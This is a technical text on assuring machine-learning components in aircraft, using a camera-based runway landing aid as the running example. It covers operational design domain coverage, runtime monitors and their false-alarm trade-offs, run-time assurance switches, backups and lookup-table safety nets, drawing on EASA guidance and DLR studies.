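The cut-off must be chosen carefully when there are many parameters. In an artificial example with five parameters, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 included 86% of the points that should have been excluded. In separate tests that included the same example, calibrated cut-offs excluded at least 93% of such points.

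### A range thinly covered by data

An ODD can list the right parameters with sensible limits and still contain regions where nobody has tested the model properly. Suppose the test data include only 40 approaches to wet concrete runways at glide angles above 3.2°, and the model makes no errors on them. The true error rate there could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. If the fleet flew 1,000 such approaches a year, that rate would produce about 70 errors, more than the 40 expected across all approaches.

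This fault may stay hidden until an airline opens a route to an airport where conditions that are rare in the data are common. Errors would then rise suddenly, and analysts would find that the ODD included these conditions but few training or test images showed them. The ODD's limits may not have to change, because more data might show that the network works in these conditions or make it possible to retrain it.

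As one check, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into cells and counting the data points in each. The number of cells grows quickly as conditions are added. With 5 bins for glide angle, 4 for visibility, 6 for the sun's height, 8 for its direction, and 3 each for surface, markings and camera condition, there are 25,920 cells, even before distance is divided into bins. The 15,000 approaches that could show an overall error rate below 2 in 10,000 are too few to put even one in each cell.

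*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the number of cells before counting. Engineers merge closely related parameters, work out which parameters depend on each other, and remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety. They then divide what remains into bins, making them finer where small changes matter more. The ODD passes only if every remaining cell contains at least one data point. Otherwise, engineers turn the list of empty cells into new test scenarios and repeat the check.

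The test case was again a vertical collision avoidance system, this time with five variables and 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues assumed that the other aircraft, the intruder, flew level, and they ignored the system's previous advice, which left 192,000 cells. They then used the aircraft's motion to derive a correlated range. A conflict requires the vertical gap to shrink to 100 feet, and the gap can close at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. With τ seconds left, the largest gap that matters is therefore

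*h*(τ) = min(1500, 100 + 3200τ/60) feet.

This is 633 feet at 10 seconds and the full 1,500 feet from about 26 seconds. They also removed cases in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 cells, 60% fewer.

The existing dataset had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these cells, or 2.6%. Before the reduction, it covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, so more than two-thirds of the cells it covered were removed as irrelevant. Nobody had collected these data with coverage in mind, but the result shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its coverage.

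The reduction is open to question. By far the largest cut came from the two assumptions made at the start, and letting the intruder climb and descend would raise the number of cells from 192,000 back to 6.1 million. Removing cases in which the aircraft are moving apart is also risky. If the network wrongly issued an advisory for a descending pilot to climb towards an aircraft above, it could create a conflict, and the coverage check would not require testing that case.

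Even full coverage would show only that someone had tried each cell. Stefani and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### Conditions that nobody can list

One could object that a complete ODD is impossible for the systems that need one, since developers use machine learning for tasks they cannot write down as rules. EASA partly accepts this, acknowledging that nobody can codify every possible background in an image and that assessing whether a dataset is complete usually takes extensive expert judgement.

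The objection is weaker for conditions such as distance, visibility and the height of the sun, which engineers can measure even if they cannot say what makes a group of pixels a runway. It is much stronger for the contents of the image, such as a new strip of pavement, a parallel road or a bank of cleared snow.

Deriving the ODD from data does not solve that second problem. The method of Christensen and colleagues can find links between parameters that somebody chose and recorded, but it cannot add a missing one. It also looks infeasible to apply the method directly to pixels, because an image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours contains 786,432 values, whereas their artificial examples had at most twelve dimensions. All three methods come from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), and their aviation tests use closely related collision avoidance systems with a handful of numerical inputs.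 None of the three papers tests its method on camera images.

EASA describes another option, a function that checks directly whether images resemble those used in development. The Daedalean use case includes such a function, which needs no list of conditions. But if the function is itself a neural network, it needs its own training, assurance and operational design domain (ODD), which is why Christensen and colleagues left such networks out of their comparison.

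A developer can also limit the unknown conditions by restricting where the aid may operate. If the OD names the permitted airports and the developer has tested the aid at each of them, the tests have included the surroundings of every runway, including features nobody listed. This stops being true when an airport builds, paves or repaints something near the runway.

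## Detecting unreliable inputs and outputs during flight

When an airport changes something near a runway, only a runtime monitor or an alert crew can catch a resulting error on the next approach. In Issue 2, EASA sets four monitoring objectives. The system should give a level of confidence in the learned component's output (EXP-04). It should check that its inputs stay inside the ODD in both range and distribution (EXP-05), that its outputs stay within specified performance limits (EXP-06), and that the confidence stays within a specified level (EXP-07).

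Most monitors calculate a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. They differ in whether the score comes from the operating conditions, the image, the network's internal signals or the output.

### Range checks on operating conditions

The simplest monitor compares measured conditions with the limits of the ODD. If *x*ⱼ is the measured value of parameter *j*, and the ODD allows values from *l*ⱼ to *u*ⱼ, the rule is:

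alarm if *x*ⱼ < *l*ⱼ or *x*ⱼ > *u*ⱼ for any *j*.

A correlated range adds a rule that relates two measurements, such as an alarm when the distance to the runway exceeds half the visibility. The monitor can take its measurements from satellite navigation, attitude sensors, weather reports and a clock, so it does not have to rely on the camera.

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight test of such a monitor at DLR. The learned component was a network for detecting people on an air taxi's landing pad. A six-rotor drone carried the camera, and mannequins stood in for the people. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10° of vertical, and flight inside set areas of an airfield. The team chose these limits based on the available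 training data and engineering judgement. The monitor calculated the height above ground by subtracting the terrain height on a stored map from the altitude measured by satellite navigation.

The drone made 12 flights in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images. Some flights deliberately went outside the operational design domain (ODD), with heights of 10 and 80 metres, speeds of 15 metres per second and a camera tilted by 45°. The team labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 mannequins. Across all the labelled images, the network detected 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In images taken inside the ODD, it detected 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its detections were correct.

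The improvement is large partly because the drone flew far outside the limits. The detection rates imply that at least two-fifths of the mannequins appeared in images from outside the ODD, and a fleet in normal service would spend much less time there. The network missed 13% of the mannequins even when every parameter was in range, and a range check cannot prevent those misses.

### Comparing the image with the training images

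An image can meet every listed limit and still look unlike anything in the training data. To detect such out-of-distribution inputs, a monitor usually reduces each image to a few numbers and compares them with the corresponding numbers for the training images.

Torens and colleagues used four: brightness, colour saturation, the share of pixels that lie on edges, and entropy, which is low when an image has little contrast. If *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey level *i*, the entropy is

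*H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*), summed over the 256 grey levels.

They fitted a curve to the training values of each property and looked for cut-offs beyond which there were too few data to trust the network. With cut-offs at the lowest and highest 1%, a monitor raises an alarm if any property falls outside the central 98% of its training values. If the four properties were independent, this rule would reject about 8% of ordinary images (1 − 0.98⁴).

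Checking properties one at a time misses odd combinations. Torens and colleagues therefore also used the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the way properties vary together:

*D* = √((*s* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*s* − *μ*)), with an alarm if *D* > *c*.

Here *s* is the list of properties for the new image, *μ* holds their averages in the training data, *S* is the covariance matrix, which describes how they vary together, and *c* is the cut-off. Suppose brighter images of runways usually have more edges, with a correlation of 0.9. An image two standard deviations above average in both brightness and number of edges has a distance of 2.1. An equally bright image two standard deviations below average in edges, perhaps because of haze, has a distance of 8.9, although the one-at-a-time rule would accept both images.

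On the last DLR flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value never exceeded 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the other images. A threshold between these values would have separated the two groups perfectly, but this was only one fault, and a severe one.

EASA and Daedalean had already examined the limits of such methods in 2021, in a joint study of a camera system that detects other aircraft. The study's report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), explains that if the few numbers do not fit the training distribution, neither do the images, but images can also differ in ways that the numbers do not capture. For example, a new strip of pavement may leave the brightness and the number of edges almost unchanged.

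Averaging over a whole frame can also hide a local problem. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, glare that adds 0.5 over 2% of the frame raises the average by only 0.01, even if that 2% contains the runway. Cima and colleagues suggest measuring parts of the image separately. They also warn that brightening a dark image brings it back into range without restoring detail the camera failed to record.

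A more powerful option is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then rebuild it. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar scenes badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy can trigger an alarm. The autoencoder can respond to a scene's content as well as its brightness, but it is harder to establish which differences it will detect.

### Signals from inside the network

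Other monitors use the values that the network calculates on the way to its output. To build a box monitor, engineers run the training images through the network, record these values for each correct detection, and sort them into groups. The smallest and largest values of each signal in a group form the sides of a box. In flight, the monitor raises an alarm if the new values lie outside every box.

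Developers can also train the network to output an error margin with each position. The margin is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the network's 95% margins contain the true position 95% of the time. Cima and colleagues note that modern networks are often poorly calibrated. Engineers can rescale the margins using data held back from training, but this correction applies only to inputs similar to that data, so a narrow margin on an out-of-distribution image is not evidence that the position is right.

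A third approach is to run several separately trained networks and use the spread of their estimates as the score. Suppose five networks estimate that the aircraft is 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 metres left of the centreline. The standard deviation is 4 metres, enough to trigger an alarm set at 3 metres. But if all five misclassify a new strip of pavement as part of the runway, their estimates might be 12, 12, 13, 13 and 13 metres. The standard deviation is then only half a metre, so the alarm does not trigger even though every estimate is wrong.

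*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) takes the surroundings into account in its estimate. In its example of a self-parking car, a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked probabilities, combines uncertainty about the model and its data with current measurements of conditions such as fog and light. A similar estimate for the landing aid could fall whenever the sun was low and the runway wet, even if the landing aid's own margin stayed narrow, but someone would first have to identify that combination as dangerous.

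### Checking the output against other evidence

A consistency check can detect a wrong position without establishing what caused it. The landing aid might compare the camera's sideways position, *y*_cam, with one calculated from satellite navigation and the runway's published coordinates, *y*_sat:

alarm if |*y*_cam − *y*_sat| > 3√(σ_cam² + σ_sat²),

where σ_cam and σ_sat are the standard deviations of the two positions' normal errors. If they are 2 and 3 metres, the threshold is 10.8 metres. Assuming normally distributed errors, a single comparison would then catch a steady 10-metre error only 41% of the time. With a satellite position accurate to 1 metre, the threshold falls to 6.7 metres and the figure rises to 93%. An aircraft with such an accurate reference has less need of the camera, though the camera could still serve as a backup if the satellite signal failed.

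Comparing each position estimate with those from earlier frames can reveal errors without a second sensor. If the estimated position jumps 12 metres sideways in a fifth of a second, the network must have made an error, because no airliner moves sideways at 60 metres per second. This check catches isolated bad frames but misses steady errors that persist across frames. Cima and colleagues expect steady errors where training data are sparse or the task itself is harder.

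Known facts about the airport can fill some of this gap. If a 25-metre strip of pavement were mistaken for part of a 45-metre runway, the runway would appear 70 metres wide, and the software could reject that width even if every frame showed it.

The table shows how each family would cope with four faults in the landing aid.

| Fault | Range check | Image statistics | Internal signals | Satellite position and airport data |
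|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow on the runway | Yes, if the weather data include it | Probably | Perhaps | Only if the output is wrong |
| Blurred lens | Only if something measures blur | Yes, if edges are counted | Perhaps | Only if the output is wrong |
| New strip of pavement | No | Probably not | Perhaps | Yes |
| Low sun on a wet runway | Only if the ODD excludes it | Only if the training images lack it | Perhaps | Yes, if the reference is accurate enough |

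### How many alarms would be real

The landing aid's monitor catches 95% of misplaced runways, or 38 of the 40 a year. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the 199,960 sound approaches, that adds about 2,000 alarms a year, and fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. A pilot who flew 200 of these approaches a year would get about two false alarms a year and a real one every 26 years.

The proportion is so low because errors are rare. An alarm multiplies the odds of an error by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 95 here. Before the alarm, the odds are about 1 to 5,000, and afterwards they are 1 to 53. For half of the alarms to be real at the same catch rate, the monitor would have to raise false alarms on no more than about 1 in 5,300 sound approaches.

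The developer can move the threshold, but this trades one kind of mistake for the other. Suppose that the monitor's score follows a bell curve on sound approaches and another curve of the same width, centred higher, on misplacements. Three thresholds would then give these yearly results:

| False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
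| 0.1% | 32.4 | 7.6 | 200 | 14% |
| 1% | 38 | 2 | 2,000 | 1.9% |
| 5% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 10,000 | 0.4% |

The strictest threshold for raising an alarm removes 90% of the false alarms but leaves nearly four times as many undetected errors as the authority allows. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% catches 1.6 more errors a year but adds 5,000 false alarms for each additional error caught. How many false alarms an airline can tolerate depends partly on how the crew should respond to an alarm.

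Adding a second monitor lets the developer trade missed errors against false alarms. Suppose both monitors have the original rates and fail independently. If either can raise the alarm, they miss 1 error in ten years but raise about 4,000 false alarms a year. If both must agree, they raise 20 false alarms a year and 64% of alarms are real, but they miss about 4 errors a year, twice the limit.

These rates apply to whole approaches. The aid films the last 6 km of each approach for about 86 seconds, producing five outputs a second, or about 430 in total. If the monitor raised false alarms on 1% of them at random, it would interrupt nearly 99% of approaches. Waiting for several suspicious outputs in a row before raising an alarm reduces these interruptions, but the aircraft flies another 70 metres towards the runway each second.

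### Unusual images and wrong answers

A catch rate 95 times the false-alarm rate is very optimistic compared with the results of the most relevant published experiment. In that experiment, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds runways in images. Their paper, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (April 2026), aims to bring together methods that separate research communities had developed.

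Monitors can be grouped by the threat each one addresses. Operational design domain (ODD) monitors check for conditions outside the specified limits. Out-of-distribution monitors check for inputs that are inside the ODD but unlike the training data, using only the input and related measurements. A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it gives a correct answer, and nobody can map this set completely in advance. Out-of-model-scope monitors use the network's internal values or outputs to check for signs that it has made an error.

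Dario and colleagues used LARD, a public dataset of runway images. Only 64% of its 12,212 synthetic training images met the position and attitude limits of their ODD, so they removed the rest. They trained a compact object-detection network to draw a box around the runway, using 6,410 images of 22 runways, and tuned it on 1,458 images of 5 others. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, including some images outside the ODD. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. An image counted as an error if the network missed any runway or drew any wrong box.

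The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. The out-of-distribution monitor applied the quantile rule to the same four image properties as the DLR test, and the out-of-model-scope monitor used boxes around internal values.

Safety gain is the share of all test images that were errors and were rejected by the monitor, residual hazard is the share that were errors but were accepted, and availability cost is the share that were sound but were rejected. Without a monitor, the residual hazard was 20.2%. With all three monitors, the residual hazard was 10.5%, the safety gain 9.7% and the availability cost 31.1%. Dividing the number of rejected errors by all errors, and the number of rejected sound images by all sound images, shows how well each monitor distinguished the two.

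| Monitor | Erroneous images rejected | Sound images rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 1.1 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 8% | 2.4 |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 1.2 |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have a ratio of 1, so the ODD and out-of-distribution monitors did little better than chance. The network was wrong on 22% of the images outside the ODD and on 20% of those inside, a far smaller difference than in the DLR test. An ODD monitor improves safety only if the network performs worse outside the ODD.

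Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, and together the three did catch many more errors than any one of them. But three unrelated monitors with the same individual rates would catch about 51% of errors, slightly more than these three did. Combining the monitors also meant rejecting more sound images. After the three had rejected 41% of all images, the network was still wrong on 18% of the rest. If the same rates applied to whole approaches, the landing aid's monitors would miss 21 of the 40 yearly errors and withdraw the guidance on 78,000 sound approaches.

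This comparison is a harsh test of the monitors. The network was small, its error rate was about 1,000 times that of the landing aid, and some of its errors may have been boxes that were only slightly too loose. The monitors were simple and judged each image on its own. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is not yet good enough for safety-critical use.

A second experiment shows that unusual inputs do not always cause errors, and that errors also occur on ordinary inputs. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption, each at three strengths, to the test images. In the strongest artificial fog, the network was still right on 71% of images, but the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 94% of those. Rejecting so many usable images may be acceptable if fog is rare or outside the ODD. It is more dangerous to accept images that the network gets wrong. In the original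 test set, the network was wrong on 20% of the images that the same monitor had accepted as ordinary. An image can resemble the training data in every measured respect and still contain a detail that misleads the network, and an attacker can add such a detail on purpose.

### When the monitor fails with the model

The corrupted images also provide evidence that the network and the out-of-model-scope monitor can fail together. Under the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The monitor rejected only 6% of those images but 46% of the ones the network got right, so the output was more likely to be correct when the monitor raised an alarm.

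Dario and colleagues attribute the monitor's weakness to its dependence on the network, since whatever disturbs the network can also disturb the values the monitor reads. A simpler reason may be that the monitor examines the internal values behind each detected runway, so it may have nothing to examine if the network detects no runway.

The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image with the strongest noise, so it covered this weakness completely. But with frosted blur of medium strength, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor rejected only 16% of those, compared with 22% of the images the network got right. One of the same four image properties had perfectly separated taped from untaped images in the DLR test, so success against one kind of blur is weak evidence of success against another.

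The developer can test whether the landing aid's model and monitor fail on the same inputs by running both on recorded and simulated approaches, including some with added glare, blur and noise. The developer can then calculate what share of the model's errors the monitor catches in each condition.

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of these errors, the developer must test it on 59 of them, and it must catch them all. At 2 errors in 10,000 approaches, that takes about 295,000 approaches, or a year and a half of the fleet's flying. In low sun on a wet runway, where the model makes one error in 133 approaches, about 7,800 approaches would be enough, but the result would apply only to those conditions. Simulation can produce usable errors faster if simulated glare affects the network the way real glare does.

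The developer should also look for shared causes in the design, such as a common camera, training set, computer, power supply or database. For example, if the developer used an airport database to label the training images, and a monitor based on satellite navigation takes the runway's coordinates from the same database, a wrong entry could shift the model's and the monitor's positions in the same direction.

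### What assurance the monitor needs

The monitor needs its own assurance because the severity of a failure can depend on whether the monitor works. In the aircraft-detection system that Cima and colleagues studied, wrong guidance was a minor failure if the system warned the crew. Without a warning, it was major, or hazardous if another aircraft posed a threat. In the landing aid, likewise, a wrong estimate of the runway's position is a major failure, but a minor one if the guidance is withdrawn. A monitor used to reduce the severity from major to minor should meet level C, the assurance level for a major failure.

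One approach puts most of the assurance into the monitor. A 2017 ASTM International standard allowed developers to use a complex function without full assurance if a trusted monitor could switch to a trusted backup. Cima and colleagues give the example of an automatic taxiing system that Cofer and others demonstrated in 2020. Its monitor could stop the aircraft if navigation sensors showed it was too far from the centreline, if conventional image processing disagreed with the network, or if an autoencoder flagged the image as unfamiliar. The designers did not trust the autoencoder enough to rely on it for safety.

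Cima and colleagues doubt that this approach works in general, because recognising an unsafe situation may be as hard as the original task, and a monitor complex enough to do it would be as hard to assure as the system it monitors. They argue that the effort would often be better spent on the monitored system, since even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, not make them less frequent. They would assign a high assurance level to the network, the tracking software and the out-of-distribution monitor together, and would not lower that level even if another monitor were added as a backup.

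Their objection applies much more to an autoencoder than to a range check or a comparison with satellite navigation. Dario and colleagues note that developers can verify and certify rule-based monitors, and conventional software standards already cover such code. An autoencoder would need its own learning assurance. It therefore makes sense to base the landing aid's safety argument on the simple checks and add learned monitors to them.

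In the DLR test, the network and the monitors ran on the same onboard computer, and Torens and colleagues acknowledge that certification would require independent hardware. They had not connected the monitors to the autopilot, so the flights tested only detection, not an automatic response.

Finally, a monitor can stop working without anyone noticing, because a broken monitor and a healthy one are both silent on most approaches. If the landing aid's monitor were not working on 1% of approaches, undetected errors would rise from 2 to about 2.4 a year, which is over the limit. A lack of alarms would reveal the fault only slowly, since even a healthy monitor has about a 5% chance of raising none in 300 approaches. A self-test before each approach would reveal it sooner. The system could give the monitor a stored image and a runway position known to be wrong, and withhold the guidance if the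 monitor raised no alarm.

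## Responding safely when the monitor raises an alarm

After an alarm, the landing aid's guidance may be wrong, and the aircraft is still covering 70 metres every second. Either another function has to take over from the network, or the crew have to fly without it. The developer must choose this fallback before approval and show that it works in the time available.

### Leaving the ODD and leaving the OD

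EASA asks for different responses depending on which limit the aircraft has crossed. If the aircraft is outside the ODD of the learned component but inside the OD of the whole system, airlines may still use the system, so the component or the rest of the system has to behave safely by other means. If the aircraft is outside the OD, EASA accepts that the system cannot fulfil its function, but the applicant must provide monitoring, alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe without it.

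The landing aid's OD allows any daytime approach, but its ODD requires the sun to be at least 5° above the horizon. If the sun is at 3°, the crew may still expect guidance, and the aid could draw the runway from satellite navigation and published coordinates instead of the camera. If visibility falls to 3 km, below the OD's 5 km minimum, the aid removes its guidance and alerts the crew, who follow the procedure for flying without it.

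The applicant sets both limits, so it can narrow the OD instead of building a second source of guidance. If 3% of approaches took place with the sun below 5°, excluding them would prevent airlines from using the aid on 6,000 approaches a year.

A monitor can also raise an alarm because the output looks wrong, even when every condition is in range. EASA deals with this under Objectives SRM-01 and SRM-02, which have the applicant decide whether gaps in learning assurance or in the explanation of the model's behaviour leave a risk that needs another layer of protection. That layer might be a monitor that disables the learned component and brings in a traditional backup, or a switch that lets the crew turn off a distracting function. It cannot make up for a weak safety or security assessment. The objective codes may change, since the draft Issue 3 renumbers them.

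### Choosing a response

| Response | In the landing aid | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the output | The runway symbol disappears | The crew can continue without it | They may not notice that it has gone |
| Degrade to a simpler function | The display shows a less precise satellite position | A rough answer is still useful | The crew may trust it as much as the full function |
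| Switch to a conventional backup | The autopilot follows the airport's radio landing beam | The backup covers the same conditions | Some runways have no beam |
| Hand over to the crew | The autopilot disconnects and a pilot steers | The crew can see the runway and have time | They may be unprepared |
| Go around | The crew break off the landing and climb away | No trustworthy guidance remains | It needs height, time and fuel |

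Because most alarms are false, the disruption caused by a response matters. Requiring a go-around after every alarm would cause about 2,000 needless go-arounds a year. When the crew can see the runway, removing the symbol is much less disruptive than going around. For the version of the aid that only draws on a display, a sensible procedure is to remove the guidance, continue by eye if the runway is in view and the aircraft is lined up with it, and otherwise go around.

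The crew also need to know that the guidance has gone. In its advice on systems that talk to the user, EASA writes that muting a degraded system is "neither sufficient nor acceptable", and that the user must have another way to interact with it. The same reasoning applies to a display, because a pilot looking out of the window can easily miss that a symbol has vanished.

Under Objectives HF-31 to HF-33, the system should diagnose a failure, propose a solution and help the user carry it out. EASA's suggestions include explaining what went wrong, why, and when the system will work again. A pilot cannot read all that a few seconds before touchdown, so the landing aid needs a tone and a few words on the display, and can show the diagnosis later.

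### The switch

A version of the landing aid that steers through the autopilot needs an automatic switch as well as an alert. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes how to build such a switch, using an approach called run-time assurance. It replaced the 2017 edition, and ASTM lists it as active. ASTM wrote it with uncrewed aircraft in mind but expects parts of it to suit crewed aircraft too.

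The standard calls the part that lacks conventional assurance the complex function. Four assured parts surround it: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. In the landing aid, they would work as follows:

1. The input manager checks that the satellite position, the altitude and the network's output are plausible and agree with the way the aircraft is moving.
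2. The safety monitor compares the checked values with its trigger thresholds.
3. While every value is within its threshold, the switch passes the network's steering to the autopilot.
4. If a value crosses its threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function. This is the landing beam if the airport has one, and otherwise a climb.
5. The switch passes on the recovery function's steering and ignores the network.

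This protects the aircraft only where the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. If the monitor works at every airport but only 70% have a landing beam, the aircraft can use the beam to recover at 70% of airports at most, and the developer has to show that the climb is safe at the rest.

ASTM lets run-time assurance substitute for assurance during design, so developers could also update the network after certification with fewer changes to the approval. EASA is stricter and will not at first lower the assurance level of items inside a learned component, so a backup adds to learning assurance without replacing much of it.

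The landing aid's figures support EASA's caution. The monitor can miss 5% of errors and still meet the limit of 1 undetected error in 100,000 approaches, but only because the network rarely makes an error. If the developer cannot put any limit on the network's error rate, the safety case must assume that the network is always wrong, and the monitor may miss only 1 error in 100,000. A simple monitor might achieve this when checking a limit such as maximum bank angle, but is much less likely to when checking the position of a runway.

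### Letting the network back in

ASTM allows the monitor to return control to the complex function once its behaviour has become acceptable. The developer has to define "acceptable". For the landing aid, the rules might be:

- The cause of the alarm has ended in a way the system can measure. For example, the sun has gone behind a cloud.
- Every check has been clear for 10 seconds, against limits slightly tighter than the ones that trigger an alarm. Without this margin, a value close to the limit would turn the guidance on and off repeatedly.
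- The aircraft is at least 2 km from touchdown, which leaves time to respond to another alarm.
- The crew choose to re-engage the aid.

After a second alarm on the same approach, the aid would stay off until the aircraft had landed and a technician had checked it.

The 10-second wait uses up 700 metres of the approach, but a shorter wait would provide little evidence. With the less accurate satellite reference, a single comparison detects a steady 10-metre error only 41% of the time. Three independent comparisons would all miss it 21% of the time, while 50, the number made in 10 seconds, would almost never all miss it. Because satellite errors change slowly, successive comparisons are not independent, and 50 of them provide much less information than 50 independent ones would. The rules therefore also require the cause to have ended.

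### The time available

A fallback is useful only if

*t*_detect + *t*_switch + *t*_recover < *t*_hazard,

where *t*_hazard is the time from the start of the error to the harm it would cause if nobody acted. The table gives invented but plausible times for the landing aid when the crew go around.

| Step | Time | Distance at 70 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor waits for three suspicious outputs in a row | 0.6 s | 42 m |
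| The display removes the guidance and sounds an alert | 0.4 s | 28 m |
| The crew notice, look up and decide | 2 s | 140 m |
| The aircraft stops descending | 5 s | 350 m |
| Total | 8 s | 560 m |

The first three steps take 3 seconds. In that time the aircraft flies 210 metres and sinks 11 metres on a normal 3° glide path, and nobody has yet changed its course. If the error starts 1,000 metres from touchdown, the crew have 14 seconds and can complete the go-around with 6 seconds to spare. If it starts at 500 metres, they have only 7 seconds, which is not enough. These estimates are slightly pessimistic, because the descent slows as soon as the pilot pulls up. A crew who can already see the runway may also need only a small correction.

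The developer could withdraw the guidance 600 metres from touchdown on every approach, but the crew would lose it when they most need an accurate position. Acting on one suspicious output instead of three would save only 28 metres and cause many more false alarms.

The response time also affects how sensitive the monitor has to be. ASTM distinguishes between the trigger threshold, at which the switch operates, and the outer bound that the aircraft must never cross. If the aircraft does cross the bound, run-time assurance has failed. The threshold therefore has to leave room for whatever happens during the response:

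trigger threshold ≤ bound − drift speed × response time.

Suppose the bound is 10 metres from the centreline and wrong guidance makes the aircraft drift sideways at 2 metres per second. If the crew take over 3 seconds after the alarm, the aircraft drifts another 6 metres, so the monitor must trigger at 4 metres. Satellite position measurements with a standard deviation of 3 metres would cause false alarms in 18% of comparisons when the aircraft is exactly on the centreline. An automatic switch that responds in 1 second allows a threshold of 8 metres, which would reduce false alarms to 0.8% of comparisons with the same sensor. Both thresholds leave out any further drift while the aircraft is being brought back, so the real ones would have to be tighter.

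### When the backup fails too

The monitor catches 38 of the landing aid's 40 yearly errors. If the backup is unavailable 1% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the network's errors, the system will switch to an unavailable backup about once every two and a half years. But suppose the backup is a conventional image-processing program that uses the same camera. Thirty of the 40 errors happen in low sun on a wet runway, and the glare may make the backup fail along with the network. The system could then switch to a failed backup about 28 times a year.

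Having several sensors does not help if the same condition disables them all. In June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic, probably because ice crystals had blocked its three airspeed probes, which were all of the same type. The autopilot disconnected, the crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

A backup can also rely on the same wrong data as the monitor. Suppose an airport closes the first 300 metres of a runway for repairs and paints a temporary threshold, but the aircraft's database still contains the old one. The network correctly finds the new threshold. The monitor compares it with the database, raises an alarm and switches to satellite guidance, which uses the same database and leads the aircraft towards the closed section. A disagreement between two sources does not show which is wrong. Unless a third source can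 settle the matter, it is safer to withdraw both and let the crew look for the threshold themselves.

EASA asks applicants to include the backup in the safety assessment and, where necessary, to set requirements for its independence from the learned component. For the landing aid, the developer must check the backup, as well as the network and the monitor, for shared causes of failure.

### Safety nets

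For a few functions, developers can find every mistake a network makes on a fixed list of inputs and store the right answers on board. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) tests this on prototypes of a collision avoidance system that advises pilots how to turn, climb or descend.

The method starts from a table that gives the correct advice for every combination of inputs on a grid. Developers train networks to reproduce the table, run them on every entry, and store the entries the networks get wrong in a smaller table, the safety net's lookup table. In flight, the software rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the lookup table, the software uses the stored answer. Otherwise, it uses the network's answer.

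| System | Grid points | Network correct | Networks | Lookup tables | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined systems gave the right answer at every grid point. On a desktop computer they answered in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and collision avoidance needs a new answer only once a second. Both would fit in a current flight management computer's 512 MB of memory.

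The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based version of the real system needs, but their prototypes cover far fewer situations. The safety net returns only the best piece of advice, which fits in one byte, so a plain list with one byte per grid point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal prototype and 35 MiB for the vertical one, each less than the corresponding safety net. They estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, less than the plain list. The method may also save memory in the full system, whose tables are much larger, but they did not test that.

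The guarantee of correctness also holds only at the grid points. The horizontal grid has a point every 9° of bearing, so the system may treat an aircraft as being more than 4° from its true direction. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net for which agreement was proved over continuous regions instead of single points, but only for one time to closest approach and fixed speeds. A safety net also cannot correct a faulty sensor, since its answer will be right only for the situation the sensor reports.

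Within those limits, developers do not need to estimate the generalisation gap, because they have checked every input on the grid. The draft Issue 3 splits LM-04, EASA's objective on that gap, into S-LM-06, which applies before training and testing, and SU-LM-14, which applies afterwards. Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net satisfies SU-LM-14.

The landing aid cannot use a safety net, because the number of possible colour images of 512 by 512 pixels has about 1.9 million digits and nobody has a table of the right answers. Speech recognition cannot use one either, nor can any prediction for which no complete reference exists. The Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude is a better candidate if its inputs fit on a grid of manageable size, because the old algorithm can supply the answers.

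### Relying on the crew

ASTM allows a human to act as the recovery function. EASA's draft Issue 3 also covers operations in which the human is remote or absent, so this option will not always exist. A crew can do things no backup can, such as recognising a temporary threshold, but they have to believe the alarm, notice errors that raise no alarm, and take over quickly.

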